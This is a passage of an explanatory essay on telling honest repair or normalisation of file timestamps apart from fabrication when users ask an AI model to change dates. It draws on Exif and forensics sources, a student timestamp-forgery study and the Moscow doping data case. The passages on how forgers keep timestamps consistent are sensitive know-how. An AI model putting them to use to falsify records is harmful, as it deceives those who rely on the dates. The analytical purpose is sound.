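# What a request to change a timestamp reveals about intent

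## Timestamps, repair and fabrication

A timestamp is a date and time that records when something happened to a file or to the thing the file is about. Cameras, computers and people all write timestamps, and many are wrong. People now ask AI assistants to change them, either to correct a wrong date or to create a false one, and the wording of the request often doesn't show which.

One user, back from Florida, uploads 212 photographs and writes, "The capture times on these are wrong. Please set them back six hours." Another uploads a contract and writes, "The signing, created and modified dates on this are wrong. Please set them back to 28 March." The first user had left the camera on home time, Central European. The parties signed the contract on 9 April, and the second user earns a bonus only on contracts signed by 31 March. Neither user mentions any of this, so the assistant sees two polite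 requests with almost the same wording.

Both resemble real cases. Houdah (2016), a maker of software that adds locations to photographs, described a summer trip to Florida with a camera still set to Central European Summer Time. A photo of a Key deer on Big Pine Key showed broad daylight but had a capture time of 10 PM. Florida is six hours behind, so the photo was taken at 4 PM. The contract example resembles a case reported by Above the Law (2021), in which an English solicitor covering cases for a colleague on holiday altered the dates on emails to make it look as though he had kept up with the work. He lost his place in the profession as a result.

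### What a timestamp records, and who writes it

Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), examine how security software reasons about time and insist that the meaning of each timestamp be stated separately from its value. A timestamp may give the moment an event happened, according to the clock of the machine that recorded it, or the later moment when a record of the event reached another machine. It may also be one of the attributes a computer keeps alongside a file, each with its own rules for when it changes. If an employee deletes a folder at 13:58 and the company's log server receives the record at 14:02, both times are correct, but anyone who mistakes one for the other will be four minutes off.

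Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves (2025) make a similar demand in *SoK*, a survey of how forensic examiners reconstruct events from digital traces. They treat every timeline entry as a time, a source and a context, which is what the time represents. They also warn examiners not to read a "last modified" value as proof that somebody modified something. The value shows how a system behaved, and an examiner has to understand that behaviour before inferring any event from it.

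A photograph shows why one file needs several timestamps. Cameras store information in image files using a standard called Exif. One date field holds the capture time, which Aware Systems' *TIFF Tag DateTimeOriginal* defines as the date and time when the original image data was created. Another holds the time of digitisation. JEITA, the Japanese industry association behind an earlier edition of the standard, notes that the two fields have the same contents when a digital camera captures an image and records the file at the same moment. They can differ when someone scans an old print. If a father took the picture in 1974 and his daughter scanned it in 2026, the file should contain both years, and both are correct. A third field records when the image file was last changed, and software should update it with every edit.

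The computer's operating system keeps another set of dates, outside the photograph. *Exploratory Analysis of File System Metadata for Rapid Investigation of Security Incidents* (Beran, Hrdina and colleagues, 2020) lists four: when the file's content was last read, when that content was last modified, when the record about the file last changed, and when the file was created on that disk. Each of the first three holds only the latest event, because the system overwrites the previous value. Copying a file from another computer usually preserves its modified time but gives it a new creation time, so the copy seems to have changed before it existed, which can look like tampering to a newcomer.

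Contracts also contain dates that people type, including one beside each signature and often one at the top from which the agreement takes effect. *"Backdating" In M&A?*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, gives the example of a purchase agreement "effective as of" 31 March 2012 that the parties signed on 4 April. Both dates can be accurate because they record different events. The word processor also writes its own created and modified dates into the file automatically.

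Every one of these depends on a clock or on someone's memory. Breitinger and colleagues point out that when a clock is wrong, all the timestamps that come from it are wrong too. Clocks that drift or fall out of step tend to be out by seconds, while a missed change of time zone puts them out by hours. The larger errors are common. *Who's Time Is It Anyway?* compared camera timestamps with GPS time, adjusted to local time where each picture was taken, for 10 million public photographs on the sharing site Flickr. The two differed by more than an hour in 37% of the photographs. The sample covers only one website's users and is weak evidence about documents, but it does mean that a very large number of people could honestly ask for what the Florida photographer asked for. The problem is milder in professional equipment. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only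 about 74% were within ten seconds of a reference clock.

### Repair, fabrication and normalisation

*Repair* means changing a timestamp to the time when the recorded event really happened. The Exif standard allows for this. According to a summary by IPTC, which sets standards for the information attached to news photographs, the 2023 edition, Exif 3.0, sorts fields by how freely software may alter them. Software may correct the capture and digitisation times if they are wrong, or fill them in if they are empty, but nobody may ever change the image's unique identifier.

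*Fabrication* means changing a timestamp to a time that the requester knows is false, or does not believe, so that someone will rely on it. The solicitor's request about his emails meets this definition because he knew when he had written them and wanted his colleague to think otherwise. The words "does not believe" cover people who don't know the true date. For example, a manager who cannot remember when she wrote a warning letter is fabricating its date if she picks a Tuesday that suits her case and wants others to rely on it, even though she doesn't know that the date is false.

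Fabrication is narrower than *backdating*, which means giving a record a date earlier than the day someone made or signed it, whether or not this deceives anyone. Lawyers use "backdating" for both proper and improper conduct. The law firm Farrell Fritz's *Guidelines for Backdating* distinguishes improper fabrication from the proper "memorialization" of something that had already happened, and says the difference is not always clear. Fredrikson, another firm, gives an example of improper backdating in which a document has a date earlier than the event it records.

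*Normalisation*, which is less familiar outside software, means setting timestamps to a conventional value that nobody should read as the time of an event. (Forensic examiners use the same word for converting timestamps from many formats into one.) The best-known example comes from reproducible builds, a method of checking that a program came from its published source code. A build turns source code into a program people can run. If independent builders start from the same source and get identical files, a tampered copy will stand out. But many tools write the current date into their output, so an untampered build on Monday differs from one on Tuesday.

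According to Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, timestamps are by far the biggest cause of mismatches between builds of the same source code. They also consider the dates close to worthless, since anyone can build an old version of a program today. They prefer to leave the date out. Where a file format requires one, the builder supplies an agreed value, typically the date on which the source code last changed. A program built in October may therefore have a date in March. The builder knows that this date is false as a record of when the build took place, but has done nothing wrong by using it. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) recommends the same treatment for timestamps inside shell scripts, Windows programs and compiled Java code. Lamb and Zacchiroli report that developers could reproducibly build over 95% of the 30,000 or more packages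 in the development branch of Debian, a widely used version of Linux.

The same edit to a timestamp can repair a record, standardize it or falsify it. Suppose someone asks an assistant to set a report's last-modified time to 9:00 on 1 March 2026. She may have finished the report then and lost the date when she downloaded the file again. She may be preparing a public archive in which every file has the date of the release. Or she may have finished on 3 March, after the deadline, and want her supervisor to believe she met it. The resulting file is identical in all three cases. They differ only in what she believes about 1 March and in who will take the date as true.

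Forensic technique is therefore of limited help here. Heinzl and Nissl note that a forged sequence of times can be perfectly self-consistent, so consistency checks alone do not establish that a record is authentic. Breitinger and colleagues observe that examiners who have detected a manipulated clock still struggle to distinguish deliberate tampering from an accidental wrong setting. An assistant at least has the request, in the requester's own words, before the edit, while an examiner has to guess at the purpose afterwards.

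Some requests fall between the definitions. The National Notary Association (2024) answered a notary in Washington State who had lost a job after refusing a title company's request to backdate some loan papers. The association guessed that the company wanted the dates on late additions to "conform" to those already in the package, which could matter when someone later sold the loan to investors. The person asking might see this as normalisation. But an investor who opens the package cannot tell that the dates were chosen to match, and will presumably take them for the days on which people signed. The association said that backdating the notarial act itself, meaning the notary's own certificate, would never be legal.

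### Four features of a request

Four things about a timestamp request are usually visible without any knowledge of the requester's motives. *Scope* is how many files the request covers. *Direction* is whether the dates move earlier or later. The *target date* is the date that a timestamp is to show after the change, and the useful thing about it is how the requester arrived at it. The *named fields* are the particular date fields that the requester wants changed, out of the many that a file may have. In the two opening requests they look like this:

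| Feature | Florida photographs | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 212 files | One file |
| Direction | Earlier | Earlier |
| Target date | No single day: six hours off whatever each photograph already had | One named day, with no reason given |
| Named fields | Capture time | Signing date, created date and modified date |

Both requests move the timestamps in the same direction, so direction cannot distinguish them, though it may be useful in other cases. The target dates differ more than they first appear to. One request makes a six-hour change that matches the difference between two time zones, which anyone can check against a map or the daylight in the pictures. The other request's choice of 28 March is explained by a bonus that the requester has not mentioned. 31 March may be called a *threshold date*, because the consequences differ depending on which side of it a date falls, but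 an assistant that does not know about the threshold cannot tell it from any other spring day.

### How much one feature proves

It is tempting to go through that table and mark the right-hand column as suspicious. Whether it deserves the mark depends on a comparison, and forensic scientists have a standard way of making it. *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) introduces the *likelihood ratio* as a comparison of how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses that exclude each other. For a feature of a timestamp request, it is

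P(feature | fabrication) / P(feature | not fabrication)

The numerator is the probability of seeing the feature in a request to fabricate, and the denominator is the probability of seeing it in any other request. A ratio above 1 is evidence of fabrication, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that 80 of every 100 fabrication requests concern a single file, compared with 40 of every 100 other requests. The likelihood ratio for "one file" is then 0.80 / 0.40 = 2. The remaining 20 and 60 requests concern several files, so the ratio for "several files" is 0.20 / 0.60, or one third. On these figures, the contract's scope counts modestly towards fabrication and the photographs' scope counts somewhat more strongly against it. The likelihood of fabrication also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all timestamp requests that are fabrication, so a ratio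 of 2 does not by itself make fabrication twice as likely as honesty.

People tend to forget the lower half of the fraction, which is how often the feature appears in other requests. Both opening requests claim that the existing dates are "wrong". Suppose 90 out of 100 fabricators make this claim, which gives them an honest-looking reason for the edit. If 90 out of 100 people whose dates really are wrong also make it, the ratio is exactly 1 and the claim is not evidence of fabrication. Conversely, a feature that appears in only 5 of every 100 fabrication requests, but in 1 of every 1,000 others, has a ratio of 50. Its presence is strong evidence of fabrication, although most fabrication requests lack it.

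There is a complication in the words "not fabrication", which cover a mixed crowd. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, set out the arithmetic for such cases. Both are statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One lists the separate scenarios on each side, gives each a weight according to how common it is on that side, and takes the weighted average of the probabilities. The 40 in 100 above might come about as follows. Three quarters of the other requests are repairs, half of which concern one file, and one quarter are normalisation, of which a tenth do:

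0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.40

Now move the assistant to a software company, where the proportions are the other way round:

0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.20

The ratio for "one file" rises from 2 to 4, making the feature stronger evidence, because the mix of innocent requests has changed. Fabricators, people who repair and people who normalise all behave as before.

Lund and Iyer object to a forensic expert giving a juror a single likelihood ratio as though it were a measured property of the evidence. The ratio depends on the scenarios the expert thought of and the weights the expert gave them, and a juror might reasonably have chosen others. They would accept a ratio that comes with an account of how much it changes under different reasonable assumptions. Their warning has some force for timestamp requests. A figure for "one file" means little unless readers know whose requests it came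 from, and real figures would require a large collection of requests whose purpose someone had established independently.

### Whether the date is false, whether the requester knows, and whether anyone is deceived

The everyday phrase "fake date" combines three questions that can have different answers. One is whether the new date is false, which depends on what happened in the past, and the requester can be mistaken about that. If the Florida photographer accidentally adds six hours instead of subtracting them, the deer photo moves to 4 AM and every timestamp in the album goes from six hours off to twelve, but he hasn't lied to anyone.

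Knowing that a date is false also doesn't settle whether anyone will be deceived. The Debian developer knows that the build did not happen in March, and so does everyone who understands the convention. Whether an early date on a contract misleads anyone depends largely on what else the contract says. When there is a long gap between an event and the signing of the contract that records it, Farrell Fritz prefers to show both the signing date and the earlier effective date, which keeps the early date from misleading a reader.

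People can also knowingly offer others a false date to rely on and see nothing wrong with it. A litigator, writing in Amundsen Davis' *Backdating*, recalled that ordinary business people had offered him backdated documents for use in lawsuits a dozen times or more. By his account, none of them thought it even slightly shady. This is one lawyer's recollection, but it suggests that fabricators won't always sound furtive. A request is for fabrication if the date is false and others are meant to rely on it, even if the person asking has a clear conscience, so a relaxed tone probably shouldn't reassure an assistant much.

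The four features of a request are evidence of different things. Scope mostly bears on whether the existing dates are wrong, because a bad clock affects every file that depends on it, so a person repairing the damage will usually have more than one file to fix. The target date is better evidence of what the requester believes. Someone who worked it out from a time zone, a ticket or a diary has a reason to think it true and can give that reason. The direction of the change is almost no evidence of belief. It matters mainly when a threshold date is nearby and somebody stands to gain from being on the other side of it. The named fields mostly bear on who will rely on the result, since different people look at different fields. A family sorts its photo album by capture time, while an accountant or a court will read the date beside a signature.

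## One file or many, and whether every file moves by the same amount

If a camera's clock is seven hours fast, every photo's timestamp is wrong by the same seven hours. The natural correction is a *uniform offset*, the same amount of time added to or subtracted from every timestamp in the group. A request to move a large batch by one amount therefore looks honest and often is, but people who forge records also have reasons to use a uniform offset, and some honest repairs can't use one.

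### One correction for 400 photographs

Suppose a woman flies from London to Denver, forgets to change her camera's clock and takes 400 photographs in nine days. Denver is seven hours behind London. Here are three of the pictures:

| Photograph | Taken at | Time the camera recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 3 June, 08:10 | 3 June, 15:10 |
| Street market | 3 June, 08:25 | 3 June, 15:25 |
| Thunderstorm | 3 June, 20:20 | 4 June, 03:20 |

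The camera has the wrong hour for all three and the wrong day for the storm, but the gaps between them are right. The market comes 15 minutes after breakfast in both columns, and the storm comes 11 hours and 55 minutes after the market. If the clock is fast by an amount c, and two pictures were really taken at t₁ and t₂, the gap between the recorded times is

(t₂ + c) − (t₁ + c) = t₂ − t₁

The error cancels, whatever its size. Subtracting seven hours from all 400 timestamps therefore corrects every one and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. If she corrected all but the street market picture, its timestamp would still be 15:25 and it would appear among the afternoon's photographs. The correction should cover everything the camera took while its clock was wrong.

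Software for merging several people's photos of the same event depends on this arithmetic. *Automatic Synchronization of Multi-User Photo Galleries* (2016) assumes that the time differences within one device's gallery are correct, which leaves only one number to estimate for each pair of galleries, the offset between them.

An honest request can involve an odd-looking offset. In *Digital Photo Creation Dates*, a husband describes several thousand photographs that his wife took on a family trip to Antarctica and Argentina with a camera clock that was wrong by 15 hours and 5 minutes. As far as he could tell, she had confused morning with afternoon when she set it (12 hours), nobody had allowed for daylight saving (minus one), and the family had travelled across four time zones (plus four). He attributed the last five minutes to careless setting and months of clock drift. He corrected all the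 pictures from her camera with one offset and left those from the family's phones unchanged, because the phones had recorded local time correctly. An honest request can therefore cover only part of an album.

### The pattern each clock fault leaves

Clocks go wrong in several ways, and not all of them produce a constant error.

| Fault | Pattern across the batch | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong time zone | Same error throughout, until the camera enters another zone | One offset for each zone |
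| Missed daylight saving | Correct until the clocks change, then one hour out | One offset, for the later files only |
| Morning set as afternoon | Twelve hours out throughout | One offset |
| Slow drift | Error grows with the time since someone set the clock | An amount that changes from file to file |
| Clock that keeps resetting | The same few minutes or hours, over and over | A separate date for each file |

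Daylight saving can also affect a whole batch. A contributor to *Geotag and the time shift option* (2009), an exchange about photo software, checked his boss's Nikon and found that he had caused the error himself by setting the clock to the right time and then switching on the daylight saving option, which moved it forward an hour. When someone owns several cameras, the error may affect only some of the files. A naturalist in *A bit of trouble with Daylight Saving Time* had used three cameras in a month. One was on the correct time, one was an hour out, and the owner wasn't sure about the third. This person might reasonably ask to change some files by an hour and leave others from the same afternoon as they are.

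Mistakes between morning and afternoon can go unnoticed for a long time. In Lewis's (2024) forum thread *Reliability of information returned by DateTimeOriginal*, a regular user of ExifTool, a program for reading and editing the information inside photographs, recalls correcting a year's worth of pictures for a friend whose camera was 12 hours off. Suppose a camera's owner sets the clock at 9 a.m. on Monday but enters 9 p.m. A picture taken at 3 p.m. that day will be stamped 3 a.m. on Tuesday. Changing a.m. to p.m. without changing the date would make it 3 p.m. on Tuesday, a day late. Subtracting 12 hours gives the correct time, 3 p.m. on Monday.

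Drift is different because the clock runs at the wrong speed. *Cameras as clocks* (Welty, Bartholomaus and colleagues, 2013) measured it for glacier research, where a photograph may have to match an earthquake sensor's record. The paper reported daily errors ranging from a fraction of a second to about a second, which can add up to several minutes within a few months. Two cameras in a heated room, one watched for 31 days and the other for 76, drifted at an effectively constant rate. Two others spent the year outdoors beside an Alaskan glacier, and their drift rates differed by a factor of four between summer and winter.

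When a camera's clock drifts, the pictures in a batch need different corrections. A contributor to *Accuracy of Camera Clocks*, a discussion begun by West, had surveillance cameras that lost a minute a day unless they could check the time over a network. After 30 days, pictures from the first day would need one minute added and pictures from the last day would need 30. Adding 15 minutes to everything would leave the first day's pictures 14 minutes too late and the last day's 15 minutes too early. At a steady temperature, the owner can use a correction that grows by the same amount each day. Outdoors, the drift varies with temperature, so even that correction will be wrong for part of the year. Either way, the correction has to change the gaps between pictures, because the clock recorded them wrongly.

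People can also blame drift for errors that have another cause. In *Vacation pics and geotagging*, ExifTool's author, posting as exiftool (2009), describes coming home from two weeks away to find his camera 2 minutes and 34 seconds fast. He took this for a drift of 11 seconds a day and planned to add a feature to the program to correct for it. But when he tested the camera for three weeks, it drifted only about two seconds a week. He concluded that he had either corrected the pictures twice or reset the clock after taking the first one. If he had acted on his first theory, he would have asked in good faith for a sliding correction that made many of the timestamps worse.

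Timestamps from a clock that keeps resetting are the hardest to repair, because the gaps between them are wrong as well as the dates. Another friend of the ExifTool user had a small camera whose clock restarted every few minutes, so every picture was dated 1 January 1980, between midnight and 1 AM. Shifting every timestamp by the same amount would still leave a holiday and a later birthday within the same hour. The owner has to find a date for each picture separately, and the resulting list may look much like one that someone has invented.

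Researchers have lost data to the same fault. *Limitations of recreational camera traps for wildlife management and conservation research* (2015) describes automatic cameras that photographed animals visiting carcasses. The time settings were stable for only two fortnights, one in November 2011 and one in January 2012, so the researchers compared only those periods. They had over 25,000 images but could not identify separate visits by animals, because clocks had reset themselves and disagreed with each other. *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* describes a larger project in Tanzania, where damage by animals or weather left some cameras with wrong timestamps on only a portion of their images. The team wrote software to find and correct those timestamps.

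*Who's Time Is It Anyway?*, by Thomee, Moreno and Shamma, has the best available measurement of how common these faults are. In its Flickr comparison, 37% of photographs were more than an hour out. That figure combines all the causes, but ordinary drift can't account for much of it, because a clock that gains a second a day needs nearly ten years to be an hour wrong. Most of the 37% probably comes from time zones, half-day mistakes, resets and clocks that nobody ever set, and several of these do call for a uniform offset. But the figure is a share of photographs, and one careless owner may contribute thousands, so we can't use it to estimate what share of *requests* would be for a uniform offset.

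### Forgers use uniform offsets too

A uniform offset would be excellent evidence of a repair if it appeared only in repairs. The main reason to doubt that it does is an experiment in which Vanini, Gruber and colleagues asked students to forge the order of two events on a running computer (*Understanding Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering*, 2025).

The students were taking an advanced course in digital forensics at a German university. Each received a copy of a Windows computer with 14 minutes of invented activity on it. A suspect receives an email mentioning some "hot material", then opens another that makes clear the material is illegal. A minute later he searches for it, downloads several pictures, which in the exercise were of rhinoceroses, and shuts the computer down. The students had two weeks to make the download appear to come before the second email, so that the suspect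 would seem not to have known what he was downloading. They kept a log of their work and answered questionnaires, and three gave interviews. Of the 35 students in the course, 17 started the study and 10 completed the forgery.

Five of the ten students moved the email and left the download where it was, and the other five did the reverse. Either way, they had to change several related records and keep them consistent. A picture, for example, should not appear to arrive before the visit to the web page it came from. According to the extended version of the study, *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025), most of the students shifted the timestamps by a constant amount. One accidentally gave all the timestamps the same value, and others missed some of the computer's own file dates. Either mistake could reveal a forgery.

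The students chose a constant offset because it preserves the gaps between timestamps, which is also why it works as a repair. The woman in Denver wants breakfast to stay 15 minutes before the market because it happened that way, while a forger moving the same morning to a different day wants to keep that gap because a reader might check it. Either edit preserves the order and spacing of the files, so these can't show whether the new dates are true.

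The study is too small and narrow for this finding to be treated as a rate. With ten participants, "most" could mean six. Vanini and colleagues point out that all of them were students with similar backgrounds and that the study had only one scenario. That scenario also favoured offsets, since it asked the students to move an event that had left a cluster of linked records. The students had studied forensics and knew that somebody might look for inconsistencies. A person who asks an assistant to change the dates on six invoices may be much less careful and simply name six convenient days.

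Even so, the experiment affects the likelihood ratio. Suppose that, among requests covering several files, 70 of every 100 honest ones ask for a uniform offset. Someone who imagines that forgers pick dates one by one might guess that only 10 of every 100 fabrication requests do the same. The ratio would be 0.10 / 0.70, or about 0.14, which is fairly strong evidence of honesty. If the true number for fabrication is 60 in 100, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86, and the uniform offset is almost no evidence. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the lower ratio depends on a guess about forgers, and the only experiment on the subject suggests that guess is too low.

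A request to move different files by different amounts isn't reliable evidence of deception either. The person may have a clock that drifts or resets, or three cameras set to different times.

It may be more useful to look at *which* files move. A clock fault affects pictures according to their camera and date, whatever they show. The Antarctic photographs needing correction all came from one camera, and a missed change to summer time affects everything after a particular night. In the students' forgery, only the records connected with one event moved, while the rest of the computer's history stayed the same. If someone wants to change 12 of 400 photographs, and those 12 are the only ones taken with a second camera, a clock fault explains the choice. If they are the only ones that show a damaged car, a clock fault doesn't explain it, although there might be some other honest explanation.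 An assistant can often see this from the files or find it out with one question.

Some requests ask for the *same date* on every file. Unlike moving every file by the same amount, this removes the gaps between their dates. It is the usual result of normalisation, but it can also be an accident, as it was for the student who overwrote everything with one value. Vanini and colleagues mention files dated 1 January 1970, the day from which many computers count time. Somebody may have chosen that date deliberately, or a program may never have filled the value in. A single shared date is usually unconvincing in a forged series of events, because few real series happen all at once, but it would work well for forged forms that people supposedly signed at one meeting.

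### When the request covers a single file

Many fabrications need only one file. A bonus may depend on the date of one contract, or an alibi on one photograph from Saturday night. Changing anything else usually doesn't help, and each additional edit is another chance to make a mistake. Four of Vanini's students worried that moving the download, which involved more files, would make errors more likely. One of them said the idea was "to change as little as possible". The five who moved the email rather than the download agreed that it looked easier, mainly because there was less data to change.

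However, this pressure to keep forgeries small depends on how much work the edits take. An assistant that can edit 400 files as easily as one removes much of that work. Some of the less experienced students had already turned to AI tools while preparing for the task. If bulk editing becomes effortless, fabrications may be small less often than they were when people had to make each change by hand.

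Honest requests to change the date on one file often have nothing to do with a wrong clock. Someone who types 2025 on an invoice in the first week of January 2026 has one document to correct, and the invoices from December are fine. A woman who scans her father's photograph from 1974 may find that her software has entered the date of the scan as the capture time. If she scans a whole box of prints, she will have many files to correct, but shifting them all by the same amount would be wrong. Two prints scanned a minute apart may come from 1974 and 1981, so their corrections have to differ by seven years.

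Clock faults can also produce small requests, because people don't always care about the other files. When the naturalist with three cameras asked whether to correct every time, one reply doubted that it mattered much. Other people split the work into batches. In *How to batch correct times on observations for incorrect clock?*, a user with about 100 wildlife observations to fix gets advice to work day by day, in small batches, to avoid losing track. An assistant helping this person might receive a dozen small requests and never realize that they belong to one repair.

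How much a request to change a single file reveals depends on the reason the requester gives. A man might say that his camera's clock was four hours out and ask to change the timestamp on one picture from Saturday evening. If the clock was out, the pictures taken just before and after it are wrong too, and changing only one will put it out of order. He may have deleted the others or want to frame only this one, but his request fits his explanation less well than a request to change the whole evening's pictures would.

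How much a single-file request suggests fabrication depends on the reason given, as some more invented figures show. Suppose that, among requests that blame a clock, 70 of every 100 fabricated ones cover a single file, compared with 20 of every 100 honest ones. The ratio for "one file" is 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5. Suppose also that, among requests that blame a typing mistake, 90 of every 100 cover a single file whether they are fabricated or honest, since a typing mistake usually affects only one. The ratio is then 1, so the small scope isn't evidence either way. A forger who thinks about this will claim a typing mistake, so the stated reason is weak evidence by itself.

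### The Moscow laboratory data

A request to change many timestamps is not necessarily safe, because people do sometimes falsify records on a large scale. *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency*, which the Court of Arbitration for Sport decided in 2020, is a clear example.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) had suspended its recognition of Russia's national anti-doping agency, RUSADA, after investigators reported organised doping in Russian sport. In September 2018 WADA restored that recognition on condition that it receive authentic data from the Moscow laboratory that had tested the athletes' samples. A WADA team copied more than 23 terabytes of data there in January 2019. WADA then alleged that someone had altered the data before handing it over. It listed nine kinds of alteration, starting with backdating and including deleted records, replaced databases and the selective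 removal of entries from the logs of users' commands.

RUSADA disputed this, partly because WADA had compared the 2019 version of the laboratory's database with an earlier copy from a whistle-blower, which RUSADA's expert argued nobody could verify. The court's three arbitrators replied that they could find enough manipulation without the earlier copy. They held, even on the stricter standard of proof that RUSADA wanted, that the data had undergone "deliberate, sophisticated and brazen" changes intended to hide the laboratory's past misconduct or to obstruct WADA's analysis. The changes took place between November 2018 and January 2019, while Russia's federal Investigative Committee controlled the laboratory. WADA did not accuse RUSADA itself of making them.

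The arbitrators thought the worst part of the affair was that someone had altered messages in the laboratory's database to implicate its former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, and a colleague in an invented extortion scheme, and to clear another employee. WADA (2021) says the planted messages supported a Russian account that the cover-ups were Rodchenkov's own scheme to extort money from athletes. RUSADA (2021) continued to reject the findings about manipulation, calling them "flawed and one-sided", and stressed that it had never had access to the data.

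The case shows that changes to a large batch of files can be dishonest, but it doesn't show how often they are. WADA copied 23 terabytes, and the altered part may have been far smaller. Most of the alterations WADA listed also removed or replaced data, so the case is better evidence about falsifying large collections of records than about moving many timestamps by the same amount. It does fit the earlier point about which files have their timestamps moved. The false messages concerned particular people, and whoever altered them had picked them for their contents. A faulty clock would also have affected the ordinary messages from the same days.

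## Earlier or later

People who suspect that a date is false usually suspect that it is too early, and the common word for the offence is "backdating". An assistant that made the same assumption would be wary of requests to move a date backward and accept requests to move one forward. It would often be wrong, because many honest corrections move a date backward and some forgers want a later date.

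### Which way an honest correction runs

A correction goes in the opposite direction to the error. When a camera's clock resets to 1 January 1980, its pictures are dated too early, and the owner has to move the dates forward by decades. The Florida photographer's clock was six hours ahead of local time, so he had to move his timestamps back. If he had flown to Tokyo instead, the clock would have been seven hours behind, and he would have had to move them forward.

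| What went wrong | The existing date is | Honest correction |
|---|---|---|
| Camera clock reset to 1980 | Too early | Later, by decades |
| Camera carried west on home time | Too late | Earlier, by hours |
| Camera carried east on home time | Too early | Later, by hours |
| Owner forgot to put the clock forward in spring | Too early | Later, by an hour |
| Owner forgot to put the clock back in autumn | Too late | Earlier, by an hour |
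| Old print got the date of its scan | Too late | Earlier, often by decades |
| Copied file got a new creation date | Too late | Earlier, by any amount |
| Someone typed last year's date in January | Too early | Later, by a year |

Copying, scanning and downloading all put a recent date on something older, so most honest requests about documents and family prints are probably for an earlier date. A clock that has lost power tends to restart at a date in the past, so correcting its files means giving them a later date.

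When computer clocks are wrong, they are usually behind. In *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017) studied more than 361 million error reports that Google's Chrome browser sent between April 2016 and March 2017. Chrome warns users when a website's security certificate appears to be outside its valid dates, which can happen when the computer's own clock is wrong. The clock was more than 24 hours behind in 6.7% of the reports and more than 24 hours ahead in only 0.05%. A file saved on a computer whose clock is behind gets a date that is too early, so correcting it means making the date later.

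The real imbalance is probably smaller. A slow clock causes trouble with any certificate a website has just started using, while a fast one does so only near the end of a certificate's life, and most sites replace their certificates before then. The figures also exclude clock errors of less than a day, such as a wrong time zone. Acer and colleagues aren't sure why so many clocks were slow. They suspect dying batteries and users who set the clock back to get around a software licence or cheat in a game. Someone who did that and now wants the right dates on his files is still asking for a repair, even though he caused the problem.

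### The most that a backward shift can prove

Direction would be most useful to an assistant if every fabricator moved dates backward. Even then, there would be a limit on how much a backward shift could prove:

P(earlier | fabrication) / P(earlier | not fabrication) ≤ 1 / P(earlier | not fabrication)

The numerator of the likelihood ratio is a probability, so it can't be more than 1. Suppose for now that all requests that aren't fabrications are repairs. If half of the repairs move dates backward, the likelihood ratio for a backward shift can't be above 1 / 0.5 = 2, however often fabricators move dates backward. If one request in ten is a fabrication, a ratio of 2 raises the chance of fabrication only to 2 in 11, or 18%.

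The limit depends on the share of honest requests that move a date earlier. The last two columns of the table below are also based on an invented figure, that 80 of every 100 fabrication requests move a date earlier.

| Honest requests that move dates earlier | Highest possible ratio for an earlier date | Ratio for an earlier date | Ratio for a later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 8 | 0.22 |
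| 25% | 4 | 3.2 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2 |

The top row might describe a repair shop for computers with slow clocks, where customers rarely want an earlier date. The bottom row might describe a service that helps families date their scanned prints. Nearly all its honest customers move dates earlier, and a slightly smaller share of its fabricators do, so a backward shift there is faint evidence of honesty and a forward shift is the one worth questioning. Normalisation can have the same effect. Developers who replace a program's build date with the date of the last change to its source code move it backward, so in a software company the limit may be close to 1.

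### Crossing a deadline

The assistant can infer more from the direction of a change when it knows the relevant cutoff date. Suppose a university essay is due on 11 May. One student asks to change her file's last-modified date from 12 May to 10 May, and another asks to change his from 9 May to 7 May. Both changes make the date two days earlier, but only hers makes a late essay appear to be on time.

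Honest corrections cross deadlines too, though short ones seldom do. If deadlines come every 30 days and files fall evenly between them, an honest two-day correction will cross a deadline in 2 cases out of 30, or one in 15. Among requests to move a date back two days, the ratio for crossing a deadline could be as high as 15 if every fabricated request crossed one. If 80 of every 100 did, it would be 12. Crossing a deadline is weaker evidence when the shift is longer. A correction of 30 days or more always crosses one, so the ratio can't be above 1.

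Files aren't spread evenly between deadlines, because people finish work close to them. People are also more likely to repair a date that someone will check. A student who finished on 10 May and lost that date by downloading the file again might not bother to restore it if there were no deadline. If 30 of every 100 honest two-day requests cross a deadline for these reasons, the ratio falls from 12 to 0.80 / 0.30, or about 2.7.

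A change that makes the requester miss the deadline is much more reassuring. A student who asks to change the date on her essay from 10 May to 12 May is making it late, and few people who falsify dates would want that.

According to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, the government expected each of England's ambulance trusts, the local bodies running the service, to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Poor results could lead to a public rating of zero stars and put the chief executive's job at risk. Health service inspectors found that staff at one trust had "corrected" response times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. The inspectors then reanalysed the data for all of England and found such corrections in about a third of trusts.

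The inspectors counted the responses on each side of the eight-minute limit. The numbers should decline fairly smoothly as response times get longer. Where they saw a jump at eight minutes, the inspectors used the calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00 to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, then compared the prediction with the records. Another trust had spikes at every whole minute because staff entering times by hand had rounded them. People correcting times to meet an eight-minute target would have no reason to create spikes at five or eleven minutes. The inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic corrections improved a trust's performance by 6% at most.

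A cluster just inside a limit can also be genuine. *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target* examined spikes in hospital stays recorded as lasting 346 to 360 minutes, just within a six-hour target. Some staff may have altered the times, but others may have hurried patients out before the six hours were up. An assistant that sees a single request has no distribution to examine, although one that edits a control room's records every day might notice repeated requests to change 8:20 to 7:50.

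### What people gain in each direction

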